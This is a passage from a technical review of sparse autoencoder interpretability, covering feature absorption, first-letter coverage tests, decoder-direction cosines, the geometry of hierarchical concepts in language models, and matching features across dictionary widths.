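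In these two cases, a coverage test would wrongly score independent concepts above nested ones. When the concepts are independent and the features are perfect, the first feature is active on a quarter of the second one's tokens by chance, so coverage is 0.25. When the concepts are perfectly nested, coverage is 0.

Real concepts vary in strength, which turns hard absorption into a mixture of hard and soft absorption. The child's decoder direction contains the two concepts in a fixed ratio, so it cannot adjust the parent's share from token to token. When Chanin and colleagues varied the parent concept's strength, the parent feature fired again as a correction. Its activation was 0.22 (a δ of 0.78) when both concepts had strength 1, 0.12 when the parent concept's strength was 0.9, and zero when it was 0.75. Whether the same pair passes the test can therefore change between tokens.

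Absorption can also occur when nesting is imperfect. In another variant, the child concept occurred without its parent 5 percent of the time. The parent feature's activation was 0.67 when both concepts were present, compared with 1 when the parent concept occurred alone. The absorption was milder, as expected, because each occurrence of the child without its parent adds a reconstruction error.

Training also favors absorption in a Top-K SAE, because absorption frees one of the k places for another feature. Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in a toy model with 12 concepts and a batch Top-K SAE, which limits the total number of active features across a batch of vectors. They set the limit to an average of two active features per vector.

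### The first-letter test

Nobody knows a language model's true concepts in advance, so Chanin and colleagues chose a concept that is strictly nested and easy to label, the first letter of a word. Every occurrence of "short" is an occurrence of a word that starts with S, and a program can label the whole vocabulary. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few solved examples, asked it for the first letter of a new word, and recorded the activation vector on that word.

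The linear probes show on which tokens the model encodes the letter, which helps distinguish SAE failures from cases where the model never encoded it. They can also be used to check whether some other feature is supplying the letter's direction.

The S feature that is inactive on "short" illustrates both uses. It is feature 6510 in a layer 3 SAE with about 16,000 features and an L0 of 59. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its activations that are correct with the share of S words it finds, is 0.81. Feature 1085 is active on "short" instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the value for 6510. But 1085 activates about five times as strongly on "short" as 6510 normally would, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

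To see whether the model uses this contribution, Chanin and colleagues set one feature at a time to zero and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to its average score for the wrong ones. Removing 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while removing any other feature changed it by less than 0.5. When they first subtracted the probe direction from 1085's contribution, removing the rest had no significant effect, so the model had been using the small S component to spell the word.

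"A is for Absorption" turns this case into a general count. For each letter, it first finds the main features, which together serve as the parent. Feature splitting can produce more than one. In one SAE, for example, one feature covers lowercase l and another covers capital L, so a test that used only the lowercase feature would report every capitalized word as a failure. A further feature counts as a main feature only if adding it raises the F1 score of a probe trained on the features by more than 0.03.

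They then collect the words that the original probe classifies correctly but on which all the main features are silent. A word counts as absorbed if the feature with the largest effect on the model's answer has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and an effect at least 1 larger than the runner-up's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classifies correctly. Suppose the probe correctly classifies 1,000 words that start with S, the main features are silent on 150 of them, and 60 of those meet the criteria. The absorption rate is then 6 percent, although the parent misses 15 percent.

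Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting cases, but report that the results change little within fairly wide ranges, such as 0.5 to 3 for the lead over the runner-up. The larger problem is that the count misses some absorption, so the published rates are probably too low. It requires a single dominant feature, which excludes absorption shared among several, and it requires silent main features, which excludes soft absorption. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer, and removing features on the original word has no effect.

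*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a standard set of SAE evaluations, relaxed these conditions. It replaces the removal experiment with a calculation of how much each feature contributes along the probe direction, so it works at every layer and allows for several absorbing features. This takes less compute, but it no longer shows that the model uses the contribution. *SAEBench* also reports a separate soft-absorption score, which *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes as detecting parents that are still active but weaker.

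### How common absorption is

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma-2-2B and some they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Absorption was more common in wider SAEs and in sparser ones, and Karvonen and colleagues confirmed both trends. It worsened as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features in every design they compared, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs.

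Zhang and colleagues, whose coverage figures for first-letter features appeared above, measured absorption in the same 36 SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They counted a word as absorbed if another feature supplied at least 40 percent of the probe direction in place of the silent main features. In Top-K SAEs with 65,000 features, the average over the 26 letters was between 22 and 32 percent at an L0 of 20 to 40. No Top-K SAE with an L0 of 160 or more exceeded 2.4 percent. For five of the SAEs, they also give the coverage of each letter's child features, which they define as features with at least half of their tokens in that letter:

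| SAE | L0 | Coverage | Absorbed share of the letter's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K, 4,000 features | 40 | 0.65 | 4% |
| Top-K, 65,000 features | 40 | 0.41 | 41% |
| Top-K, 65,000 features | 160 | 0.91 | 3% |
| Top-K, 65,000 features | 640 | 0.99 | 0% |
| ReLU, 65,000 features | 187 | 0.65 | 12% |

The last column reaches 41 percent because it pools all tokens instead of averaging over letters. The two SAEs with an L0 of 40 differ only in width, and the wider one has ten times as much absorption. But the narrow one has a coverage of only 0.65, and absorption explains little of the shortfall. The loose definition of a child feature may explain part of it, since up to half of a child feature's tokens can begin with other letters.

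The ReLU SAEs, which set negative values to zero, never exceeded an average absorption rate of 7.8 percent. However, the sparsest of them, with an L0 below about 50, had no proper letter features. Their main features were active on only 9 to 70 percent of the letter's tokens, and no other feature replaced them on the rest. A low absorption rate can therefore mean either that the parent is intact or that there is no parent.

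Across all 36 SAEs, the share of a letter's tokens that its main features missed was almost uncorrelated with the absorption rate (r = 0.15). The absorption rate correlated strongly with the share of tokens on which those features were inactive while another feature typical of the letter was active (r = 0.95). In a related count, Zhang and colleagues took the narrowest feature that was active on at least 70 percent of a letter's tokens and found that absorption accounted for only 19 percent of the tokens it missed. Many of the other missed tokens were words whose first letter the model itself encodes weakly. Among the Indonesian verbs that the probe classified correctly but the parent feature missed, absorption accounted for 1 of 84 with the prefix "ber-" and 6 of 243 with the prefix "meN-".

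It is unclear how much these rates vary from run to run. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that several SAEBench scores are noisier than researchers assume, but left out the absorption score because that score diagnoses one specific failure. Karvonen and colleagues report large differences between SAE designs on this score, so noise is unlikely to explain them, but it could explain small differences between similar SAEs.

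### Whether the absorbing feature is really a child

In the derivation, the child concept never occurs without the parent. Zhang and colleagues argue that absorption in real SAEs usually looks different. They found 7,067 absorbing features in 31 of the SAEs, and none shared as much as 70 percent of its tokens with the parent feature. Absorption itself would produce this result, since it stops the parent feature from firing on exactly the tokens where the absorbing feature fires. It less easily explains their other finding, that about half of the absorbing features' tokens in the six Top-K SAEs with the most absorption did not start with the letter.

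In the Top-K SAE with 4,000 features and an L0 of 40, for example, the main feature for S misses 682 test tokens. Other features absorb 486 of these, and feature 2108 alone absorbs 306. Feature 2108 is active on tokens such as "stasis" and "stal", but also on "estanding", "isStatic" and "RestController", so it appears to represent the letters "st" anywhere in a token. Only 56 percent of the tokens it is active on start with S. Even a perfect "starts with S" feature would cover only that share, so a coverage test would be right to reject the two features as parent and child.

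Sparsity can also favour absorption when neither concept includes the other. If two such concepts, A and B, sometimes occur together, an SAE could represent them with one feature for A alone, one for B alone, and one for both together. At most one of these features would be active at a time, and the reconstruction would still be perfect. This uses one more feature than representing A and B separately, but a wide dictionary has room for it. Finding absorption therefore doesn't establish that one concept is the parent of the other.

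Absorption is also spread across many features. In the Top-K SAE with 65,000 features and an L0 of 40, each letter has about 79 absorbing features. Most represent particular words or stems, often together with their translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "hjem". A typical one accounts for about 1 percent of the parent's misses. Someone reading the parent's strongest activations would hardly notice that one word was missing, but a test of the parent against that word's feature could return a coverage near zero.

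### Searching for absorbed pairs without labels

All these measurements need labelled concepts. Zhang and colleagues showed that the probe is unnecessary, because counting the tokens on which a child is active but no main feature is active gave almost the same ranking of Top-K SAEs (r = 0.975). But the count still requires labels showing which tokens start with S. Karvonen and colleagues point out that such tests cover only a small fraction of an SAE's features. The tests also depend on the model representing the labelled concept well, and the patterns that Karvonen and colleagues saw in Gemma-2-2B changed substantially in the much smaller Pythia-160M.

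First letters are unusually convenient to test because every word has one, the nesting has no exceptions, and labelling takes no effort. Labelling every token that expresses "deception" is much harder, as is knowing beforehand that the model has a concept of Alaska. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from letters to families of concepts, but still relies on labels. Zhang and colleagues also tried word lists. In 60 percent of cases, the feature for a list (such as weekdays) lay outside the feature for its group (such as "time"), compared with 13 percent for random subsets of the group. Letters are evidently not the only concepts whose features fail to nest, though these failures need not all be absorption.

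One group of researchers tried to detect hard absorption without labels. After absorption, the "city" feature and the "Paris" feature are never active together, but both add the city direction to the reconstruction, so any later part of the model that uses that direction should respond to either. The researchers therefore looked for pairs of features that are never active on the same token but have similar effects.

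The experiment used two SAEs from different layers of Gemma-2-2B and measured how setting a feature in the earlier one to zero changed the activations in the later one. This gave each earlier feature a list of effects, and the lists were compared by cosine similarity. In the ideal case, removing "Paris" changes the later features for both "Paris" and "city", while removing "city" changes only the later "city" feature. With the effect on "Paris" listed first, the lists are (1, 1) and (0, 1), and their similarity is 0.71. If absorbed pairs were a distinct group, a histogram of the similarities for pairs that never occur together should have had two peaks.

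The distribution of scores did not have two peaks, and the researchers could find pairs that looked like absorption at both ends of the range. Some high-scoring pairs seemed unrelated. Others had not been active together in about a million prompts, but were when someone wrote a suitable prompt. Single-token features were also a problem. The features for "Barack" and "Obama" can never be active on the same token, yet they have similar effects because both names refer to the same man. Features produced by ordinary splitting, such as those for capital and lowercase L, would also fit this pattern.

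The method can fail even in theory. If the later SAE has absorbed the same pair, its "city" feature already doesn't fire on "Paris", so removing the earlier "Paris" feature changes only the later "Paris" feature. The two lists of effects then have nothing in common. Absorption also creates an asymmetry between the encoder and decoder directions, which Chanin and colleagues suggest as another way to detect it, although other causes could produce the same asymmetry.

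### What a failed coverage test refutes

If the "Paris" feature is active on 500 tokens from many documents and the "city" feature is active on almost none of those tokens, the claim that "Paris" activating implies "city" activating is false. It is false even if absorption explains why "city" is inactive, because anyone who uses the "city" feature to find mentions of cities will still miss most mentions of Paris.

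The same result is much weaker evidence about the model. The model's activation vector on "Paris" may still contain the city direction, which the "Paris" feature then adds to the reconstruction. A probe for "city" can help test this. If the probe works well on other cities but detects no trace of "city" on the Paris tokens, the failed implication is evidence against the claim that the model represents Paris as a city. If the probe does detect "city", the next step is to check which feature supplies it. If the "Paris" feature does, the failed implication is no evidence against nesting in the model. If no feature does, the SAE has failed to capture the concept on those tokens.

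Without a probe, the SAE's width and L0 give some indication of how strongly low coverage counts against a pair. In a Top-K SAE with 65,000 features, low coverage is weak evidence at an L0 of 40, where absorption is common, and stronger evidence at an L0 of 160, where absorption is rare and most child features have an active parent. The parent's value before the cut-off may also help. In the ReLU SAEs of Zhang and colleagues, parents that were inactive on a child's tokens still ranked among the top 0.3 to 3 percent of all features by this value on those tokens. An unrelated feature would seldom rank so high, though a merely associated one might.

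However, absorption should not be used to explain away every low score, because then no parent–child claim could ever fail. Most of the misses that Zhang and colleagues examined had other causes, so it seems fair to ask anyone who blames absorption to show that the child feature supplies the parent's direction on the tokens in question.

Absorption can also lead a test to accept the wrong parent. If "city" does not fire on "Paris" but the broader feature "place" still does, a search for the narrowest feature that covers "Paris" will skip "city" and return "place" with a coverage of 1. The existence of a closer parent cannot be detected from that score.

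## What decoder directions reveal about parent and child

Coverage depends only on when two features are active. Their decoder directions show what each adds to the reconstruction, and anyone with the SAE's weights can compare these directions without running text through the model. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that coincide, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Researchers also use it to match features between SAEs, where they look for a high value. It is less clear which value would support a parent–child relation.

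### Two expectations about different vectors

A child's vector might be expected to resemble its parent's. For example, Paris is a city, so its vector should point partly in the city direction. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) derives a different expectation, that the difference between the child's vector and the parent's should be at right angles to the parent's vector.

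These two expectations are compatible. In the toy case used earlier, the model's vector is (3, 0) for a city in general and (3, 2) for Paris. The cosine between them is 0.83, so the child resembles the parent. The difference between them is (0, 2), which is at right angles to (3, 0), so the other expectation holds too.

But both expectations are about vectors for whole concepts, and a child feature doesn't have to represent the whole concept. If the "city" feature is active on "Paris" and already adds (3, 0), the "Paris" feature only has to add the remaining (0, 2). Its decoder direction is then the direction of the difference vector, and its cosine with the parent is 0. Someone who expects the child's direction to resemble the parent's would reject this pair, even though it is an ideal parent–child pair.

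Park and colleagues' test doesn't help when applied to decoder directions, because subtracting the parent's direction from the child's removes the city part a second time. If the parent's direction is (1, 0) and the child's is (0, 1), the difference is (−1, 1), and its cosine with the parent is −0.71 instead of 0. In general, if two decoder directions have length 1 and cosine c, the cosine between their difference and the parent is −√((1 − c)/2). This is zero only when c is 1, so only duplicates pass. Park and colleagues emphasize that their results need vectors with meaningful lengths, not just directions.

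### What absorption does to the cosines

In the two-concept model of absorption, the parent's decoder direction is f1 and the child's is f2 + δ·f1, where δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (the parent is silent on the child's tokens). The encoder directions are f1 − δ·f2 and f2. Since f1 and f2 have length 1 and are at right angles, the cosines follow directly:

```
decoder cosine = f1·(f2 + δ·f1) / √(1 + δ²) =  δ / √(1 + δ²)
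encoder cosine = (f1 − δ·f2)·f2 / √(1 + δ²) = −δ / √(1 + δ²)
```

| δ | Parent's activation on "Paris" | Decoder cosine | Encoder cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |

The clean pair has a decoder cosine of 0, the same as two unrelated features. The pair that looks most like parent and child by this measure is the absorbed one, in which the parent never fires on the child's tokens. Ranking candidate pairs by decoder cosine would therefore put absorbed pairs first, and a coverage test would then reject them.

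The difference test goes wrong in the same way. If the child's decoder direction keeps the length it has in this model, subtracting the parent at δ = 1 leaves f2, which is at right angles to f1. So the clean pair fails the test and the fully absorbed pair passes. This makes sense because a fully absorbed child feature has to represent the whole concept of Paris on its own, and the test was designed for whole concepts.

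The encoder cosine becomes negative because the parent can stay inactive on "Paris" only if its encoder direction subtracts what is particular to Paris. This distinguishes absorption from duplication, since two copies of one feature should have similar encoder directions as well as similar decoder directions. It doesn't prove absorption, because any two features that share content but must not fire together could show the same pattern. Comparing one feature's encoder direction with the other's decoder direction doesn't help here, because both of these cosines are 0 for every δ.

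The value of 0.71 depends on the two concepts being equally strong. Suppose the model's vector on the child's tokens is a·f1 + b·f2. The decoder cosine is then

```
δ·a / √(b² + δ²·a²)
```

With a = 3 and b = 2, full absorption gives a cosine of 0.83. When b is eight times as large as a, the cosine is only 0.12. Chanin and colleagues found roughly the same cosine between the "starts with S" probe and the feature that had absorbed "short". Most of what a model encodes about a word has nothing to do with its first letter, so the absorbed part is a small share of the feature even when the parent does not fire at all. Absorption is therefore possible even when the cosine is low, and a high cosine does not prove that the hierarchy is sound.

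### Cosines between fully covered pairs

Cao and colleagues measured cosines between decoder directions in their SAEs for layer 5 of GPT-2 small. For pairs with a coverage of exactly 1, the absolute cosine was 0.044 in a two-layer Tree SAE and 0.060 in an ordinary Top-K SAE, both with an L0 of 32. Two random directions in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional activation space have an average absolute cosine of about 0.029, so the covered pairs overlap only slightly more than random directions would.

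An average cosine near zero doesn't show that most of these pairs are clean, because we would expect the same result from good pairs, bad pairs or any mixture of them. Requiring full coverage already excludes hard absorption, where the cosine would be highest. It also lets in false pairs, such as those between the uninterpretable dense feature and its many supposed children, and these are likely to have low cosines too.

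Cao and colleagues give a reason why the cosines should be small. When two features are active together and their decoder directions overlap, both add the shared part, and the reconstruction contains too much of it. Training reduces this error by pushing the directions apart. Their algebra also covers the encoders. With k for the decoder cosine, e for encoder directions and d for decoder directions, a Tree SAE should settle near

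```
e_parent ≈ d_parent − (k/2)·d_child
e_child  ≈ d_child − k·d_parent
```

The dot product of these two encoder directions is about −k/2, so it is negative whenever k is positive. For an ordinary SAE, the same calculation gives about −k, which matches the two-concept model. But with k at 0.06, the encoder cosine would be only about −0.06. Random pairs of directions in this space often have cosines of that size, so the sign would be weak evidence about any single pair.

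The child's encoder direction is a poor substitute for the direction of its concept because its dot product with the parent's decoder direction is k − k = 0, whether or not the parent is the right one. Cao and colleagues therefore train a probe for the child's concept and compare both features with the probe. In the toy case, comparing f1 and f2 directly fails because their cosine is 0, but the probe comparison works because each has a cosine of 0.71 with the whole vector f1 + f2.

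Cao and colleagues also used encoder directions to see how the children of one parent are arranged. For each of three parents, they plotted the model's activation vectors on the children's tokens along the two main axes of variation and drew the children's encoder directions in the same plane. In two cases, the directions pointed towards the right clusters. In the third, the direction for feature 19497 pointed away from its cluster. Cao and colleagues attribute such failures to overlap between the children's activations or to axes that don't separate them. They may well be right, but if a mismatch would not count against a parent–child pair, a match is only weak evidence for one.

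### Orthogonal differences in the model's vectors

If decoder directions alone are such weak evidence of a hierarchy, one could look for it in the model's own vectors and then test whether the SAE preserves it. The orthogonality result would help here if it shows that models encode hierarchies.

Park and colleagues studied the last step of a language model, where it chooses the next token. The model has one vector for the text so far and one for each token in its vocabulary, and the dot product of the text's vector with a token's vector determines how likely that token is. Adding a vector ℓ to the text's vector changes the log-odds between two tokens by ℓ·(g₁ − g₂), where g₁ and g₂ are the token vectors. If ℓ is the vector for "animal", adding it should make animal words more likely, but it should not favour "dog" over "robin", because then it would partly be a vector for mammals. So every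 animal word must have the same dot product with ℓ, which means ℓ is at right angles to the difference between any two of their vectors. From such requirements, Park and colleagues prove that the animal vector is at right angles to the mammal vector minus the animal vector, and to the bird vector minus the mammal vector.

They tested this on 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B. They first whitened the token vectors, rescaling the space so that the coordinates were uncorrelated and had equal variance. Then they estimated each category's vector from 70 percent of its words and projected the remaining words onto it. For the noun categories, these projections were close to 1, as predicted, while those of random words were close to 0. When they shuffled the vectors among the words, the projections of the held-out words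 also dropped to about 0. This is good evidence that the categories correspond to directions, because the held-out words played no part in the estimate.

The evidence for orthogonality is weaker. Park and colleagues checked that adding a parent's vector barely changes the odds between its children's words. But as they point out, the size of this change is a dot product and does not depend on the text, so the check measures the same geometry in different units.

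*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* contains a more serious objection, which is that whitening in a space with many dimensions makes almost everything orthogonal. Its main example has six tokens, the letters a to f, in six dimensions. Whitening can put all six at right angles. Call a, b and c "bleggs", and call a, in particular, a "lant", which is a kind of blegg. The words mean nothing, but the vectors behave as the theorem says:

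```
blegg                 = (a + b + c) / 3
lant                  = a
lant − blegg          = (2a − b − c) / 3
(lant − blegg)·blegg  = (2 − 1 − 1) / 9 = 0
```

The result follows only from the list {a} being inside the list {a, b, c}, and whoever defined the categories built that in.

Gemma-2B has far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening cannot make its token vectors exactly orthogonal. But random directions in its 2,048-dimensional space are already nearly orthogonal, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. The critique reran the code of Park and colleagues on categories of unrelated words, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and found much the same pattern. It also found the pattern in token vectors from an untrained model. Words for joy were roughly orthogonal to "sadness", although opposites would be expected to have a negative cosine. On this view, orthogonality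 would be informative only if the vectors were closer to orthogonal than chance would make them.

### The co-occurrence explanation

In May 2026, Nava and Wyart proposed an explanation that preserves more of the pattern but removes most of its significance. They found that words closer together in WordNet's tree occur near each other more often in Wikipedia. A normalized measure of this co-occurrence falls roughly as 1.967·e^(−1.235·d), where d is the number of links between the words. They then built artificial word vectors whose dot products follow this curve and ran Park and colleagues' test on them.

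A small example with a dog, cat, robin and eagle shows why this might work. Dog and cat are two links apart, and each is four links from the birds. The formula gives "dog" a dot product of 1.97 with itself, 0.17 with "cat" and 0.01 with each bird, for an average of 0.54. The average is the same for all four animals because the tree is symmetrical. If the vector for a category is the mean of its members' vectors, "animal" has a dot product of 0.54 with both "mammal" and itself. The difference between "mammal" and "animal" is therefore exactly orthogonal to "animal", while the cosine between the two categories is 0.71. This example doesn't use the hierarchy, only the fact that some words are more similar than others.

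In the artificial vectors, the differences were nearly orthogonal to their parents, as in Gemma 2B. They were not exactly orthogonal even without noise, perhaps because real branches of WordNet are less regular than this one. Nava and Wyart also repeated the test with shuffled parents, comparing each child with another category's vector. The cosines then moved well away from zero in both Gemma and the artificial vectors.

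The shuffled-parent baseline shows that not every pair passes, but it is easy to beat. Subtracting an unrelated vector leaves a result that points away from that vector, with a cosine of −0.71 between them if the two original vectors are equal in length and at right angles. A true grandparent, however, should pass as easily as a parent, because the theorem applies to any category that contains the child.

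Another of their controls scrambled the vectors across the whole vocabulary while keeping the categories' word lists nested. The differences again moved away from zero, which suggests, for the argument about bleggs, that nested lists are not the whole explanation. Nava and Wyart had drawn a separate 70 percent of the words for each category, so a child's words were often missing from the parent's sample. The result therefore depended on a real similarity in meaning between the vectors, which text statistics are enough to produce.

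Their artificial vectors do contain the hierarchy, since they were computed from distances in WordNet's tree. The experiment shows that one can't infer a mechanism for handling hierarchies from orthogonality, because vectors without such a mechanism pass the same test. Gemma may still have one, and the experiments in which Sakata and colleagues edited a model's activations and changed its predictions are better evidence on that question.

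Another limitation is that these results concern a model's output vectors, while researchers usually train SAEs on its internal layers, about which Park and colleagues make no claims. Nava and Wyart looked at the middle layers of Gemma and Llama, using a related test of whether the main axes of variation follow the tree. They found a much weaker match than in the output vectors, though still above their baselines. Sakata and colleagues add that the method of Park and colleagues works only for concepts that are single tokens. This excludes most names of people, so the method can't test whether "Babe Ruth" is a child of "baseball player".

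### Displacements in 44 models

In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested both expectations on the internal layers of 25 vision models and 19 language models. They represented each concept by the average vector of its members and took the parents, children and siblings from WordNet. The cosine between child and parent averaged about 0.72. The cosine between the parent and the child-minus-parent vector was about 0. The child-minus-parent vectors of two siblings had a cosine of about −0.30. All three patterns held at every layer.

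The first two figures are consistent with a child being its parent plus something new. If the new part is at right angles to the parent, a cosine of 0.72 means that it is nearly as long as the parent. The figures also show that expectations based on concepts would be misleading if applied to features. Whole concepts have a cosine of 0.72 with their parents, while the fully covered features of Cao and colleagues have 0.04 to 0.06. The models differ, but the two numbers should be far apart even in a single model with a perfect SAE, because the child's feature leaves out what the parent already supplies.

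However, some of this pattern may be arithmetic. If a parent's vector is close to the average of its children's vectors, the differences between the children and the parent add up to roughly zero, so their dot products with the parent must average roughly zero, whatever the model has learned. If the n children are also equally far from the parent, the average cosine between two children's differences must be about −1/(n − 1), which is −0.33 for four children and −0.25 for five. How closely the individual dot products cluster around zero is therefore more informative than their average.

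The comparison between models is harder to explain away like this. After rotating one model's space to fit another's, Shang and colleagues checked whether the difference between two concepts, such as dog and cat, pointed the same way in both. The average cosine was 0.91 between language models, 0.73 between vision models and 0.49 between a vision model and a language model. Untrained networks showed almost no agreement. The directions that distinguish concepts are evidently not accidents of a particular training run. But models trained on similar data would also pick up the same statistics, so this result is compatible with the co-occurrence explanation.

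### HiPACE and the test on whole families

*HiPACE*, published by Zhang and colleagues in September 2026, tests decoder directions over whole families of concepts instead of single pairs. This is a different team from the one that measured first-letter features. The paper starts from the threshold described earlier, α²k/(k − 1), above which one shared feature gives a lower loss than separate features for k active children that each add a detail of size α. The threshold falls towards α² as k grows.

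*HiPACE* uses "absorption" for the switch to the shared feature, in which the children disappear into the parent. This is nearly the reverse of the usual meaning. Its alternative to absorption is a dictionary with no parent feature, in which each child feature contains the shared direction plus its own detail. With α = 1, such a child has a cosine of 0.71 with the shared direction and is identical to the fully absorbed child in the table above. A result about one kind of absorption therefore can't be used as a result about the other. The threshold applies only to whether the dictionary contains a shared direction, which an appendix to *HiPACE* distinguishes from whether a child feature fires on a given input and whether a feature skips some members of its concept.

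Support for the threshold on synthetic data is also weaker than it may seem. The agreement in all 30 settings came from calculating the loss of the two codes on each sample, so it mainly confirms the algebra. When the team trained Top-K SAEs on 16 of the settings, 12 switched within one step of the predicted sparsity. The other four, all with 16 children, kept a parent feature alongside features for the children's details. Someone looking for parents and children would want this mixture, but the theorem doesn't cover it because it compares only the two pure codes.

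For real SAEs, the team used Pythia-160m and families of nouns from WordNet. For each family, they derived directions for the parent and the children from the model's activations, scored how well the SAE's decoder directions matched each, and computed

```
gap = parent's score − average of the children's scores
```

If "fruit" scored 0.6 and three fruits scored 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the gap would be 0.2. A large gap means that the dictionary represents the family better than it represents the members. The theory predicts larger gaps for families with lower thresholds. The number of children affects both the gap and the estimated threshold, so the team used partial rank correlations that control for it.

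They chose the details of the procedure using 50 discovery families. At layer 6, the best family direction was the average of the members' vectors, and at layer 11 it was the main axis along which the members vary. They froze the procedure and applied it to 80 new families, of which 75 passed the filters at layer 6 and 41 at layer 11. As a null model, they replaced each family's children with children from other families and recomputed the correlation, repeating this 500 times for the new families.

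| Layer and family direction | Discovery families | New families | p against random siblings, new families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 6, average | −0.681 | −0.605 | 0.002 |
| Layer 11, main axis | −0.933 | −0.914 | 0.002 |

The correlations were almost as strong on the new families, and 0.002 is the lowest p-value possible with 500 draws. The average direction did not differ significantly from the null at layer 11 (p = 0.108), which shows that not every statistic passes the test. On the discovery families, the effect was weaker at layer 9 and absent at layer 3.

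The test that the team had preregistered was simpler and measured how often the members of a family share the same most active feature. They predicted that this measure would have a correlation of −0.6 or lower with the threshold, but they found +0.41, which falsified the prediction by their own criterion. The prediction also failed when they estimated the family direction in other ways and when they used a larger model, Pythia-410m.

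Family size appears to explain much of the failure. In a family of four, any one feature has a 1 in 4 chance of being the most active on a given member, compared with 1 in 10 in a family of ten, so small families seem to agree more. The estimated threshold contains the factor K/(K − 1), where K is the number of children, so it is also higher for small families. Together, these effects push the correlation upwards regardless of the SAE. After subtracting the chance level, the team found correlations near zero, which removes the contradiction but does not support the theory. They also report that the results changed with dictionary width, contrary to the theory, and take this as a sign that part of the failure may be real.

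The test on new families makes it unlikely that the replacement measure only fits the discovery data. But all the supporting results come from one small model and one set of public SAEs, and the team chose the measure after another had failed. Replicating the frozen procedure on a second model would add more than further analysis of this one.

The random-sibling null is a weak test of parent–child claims because it compares real families with groups of unrelated words. Any group of related words might beat it, such as "hotel", "airport" and "museum", even though none of these is the parent of the others. The team also did not match the random groups for word frequency, WordNet depth or spelling similarity. They ruled out feature hedging because the relevant features' encoder and decoder directions have a median cosine of 0.94, but in the two-concept model that value would still allow a δ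 of about 0.36, enough for noticeable soft absorption.

The intervention experiment was the most direct test of what the directions do. It added a direction to the model's activations at layer 6 and measured how much the score of the correct parent category rose relative to its rivals. The parent's direction raised this relative score by a median of 0.0523, its reverse lowered it by 0.0474, and a random direction changed it by less than 0.001. The child's direction also raised it by 0.0523. The directions therefore affect how the model treats the family, but the experiment did not distinguish the parent from the child.

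## Matching features across dictionary widths

When both features come from the same SAE, absorption can keep the parent from firing on the tokens that matter for the test. One workaround is to look for the parent in a narrower SAE. If the narrower dictionary has a "city" feature but no "Paris" feature, it has no feature that can absorb the city direction on the word "Paris". The idea comes from feature splitting, where a broad feature in a small dictionary becomes several specific features in a larger dictionary.

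### Feature splitting

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues described feature splitting in SAEs trained on a one-layer language model, with widths from 512 to over 131,000. The features fell into families. One small dictionary had a single feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, it split into three features, for letters, for digits, and for base64 that encodes readable text. The letter and digit features predict nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit feature suppresses further digits. The researchers understood the third feature only after they ran its examples through a base64 decoder, which turned every one into plain text.

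Features seem to split as dictionaries get wider, which suggests a family tree, but wider dictionaries also contain features that did not split from anything. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reports features for individual chemical elements that a smaller SAE did not represent. A matching method must therefore determine whether a feature in the wider dictionary has a parent at all, as well as which feature that parent is.

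### The matching procedure

The usual procedure is to train SAEs of several widths on the same activations, compare each feature in a wider SAE with every feature in a narrower one, link it to the most similar, and discard links whose similarity falls below a cutoff. Similarity can mean the cosine between decoder directions, the cosine between encoder directions, or how often the two features are active together.

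These measures can disagree about the same pair. In the two-concept model, f1 is the city direction, f2 is what is particular to Paris, and the model's vector on "Paris" is f1 + f2. We assume the narrow SAE has a perfect "city" feature, which serves as the parent in the last column.

| Wide feature | Decoder cosine with narrow "city" | Encoder cosine with narrow "city" | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
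| Copy of "city" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Paris", no absorption | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "Paris", full absorption | 0.71 | 0 | 1 |

Decoder cosine detects the child only after absorption, as it does within a single SAE, so a clean "Paris" feature appears to have no parent. Coverage finds the parent in every row but cannot distinguish a child from a copy.

Luo and colleagues tried all three measures in their hierarchical SAE, HSAE. They define co-activation as the share of all tokens on which both features are active. For any given child, this ranks the narrow features in the same order as coverage does, so a dense feature can come first.

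Luo and colleagues leave the 20 percent of features with the weakest matches unassigned, however strong or weak those matches are. If half the features had no true parent, at least 30 percent of all features would still receive a false one. A fixed cutoff on match strength avoids this problem, but the right value varies between models.

### From nearest to child

Every feature in the wide dictionary has a nearest feature in the narrow one, even if the two are unrelated. In GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional space, the best match for a random direction among 768 other random directions has a cosine of about 0.11, well above the average for a single random pair. Decoder directions are not random, so unrelated features can easily have higher cosines.

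O'Neill and colleagues give examples of good and bad matches among three SAEs for embeddings of astronomy abstracts, with 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 features. They linked features by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors. A feature for periodicity appeared in all three SAEs, and the larger ones also had more specific relatives, such as a feature for quasi-periodic oscillations in blazars (bright galactic nuclei). The blazar feature was very dissimilar to the others in the family, even though the family looks like a clean split.

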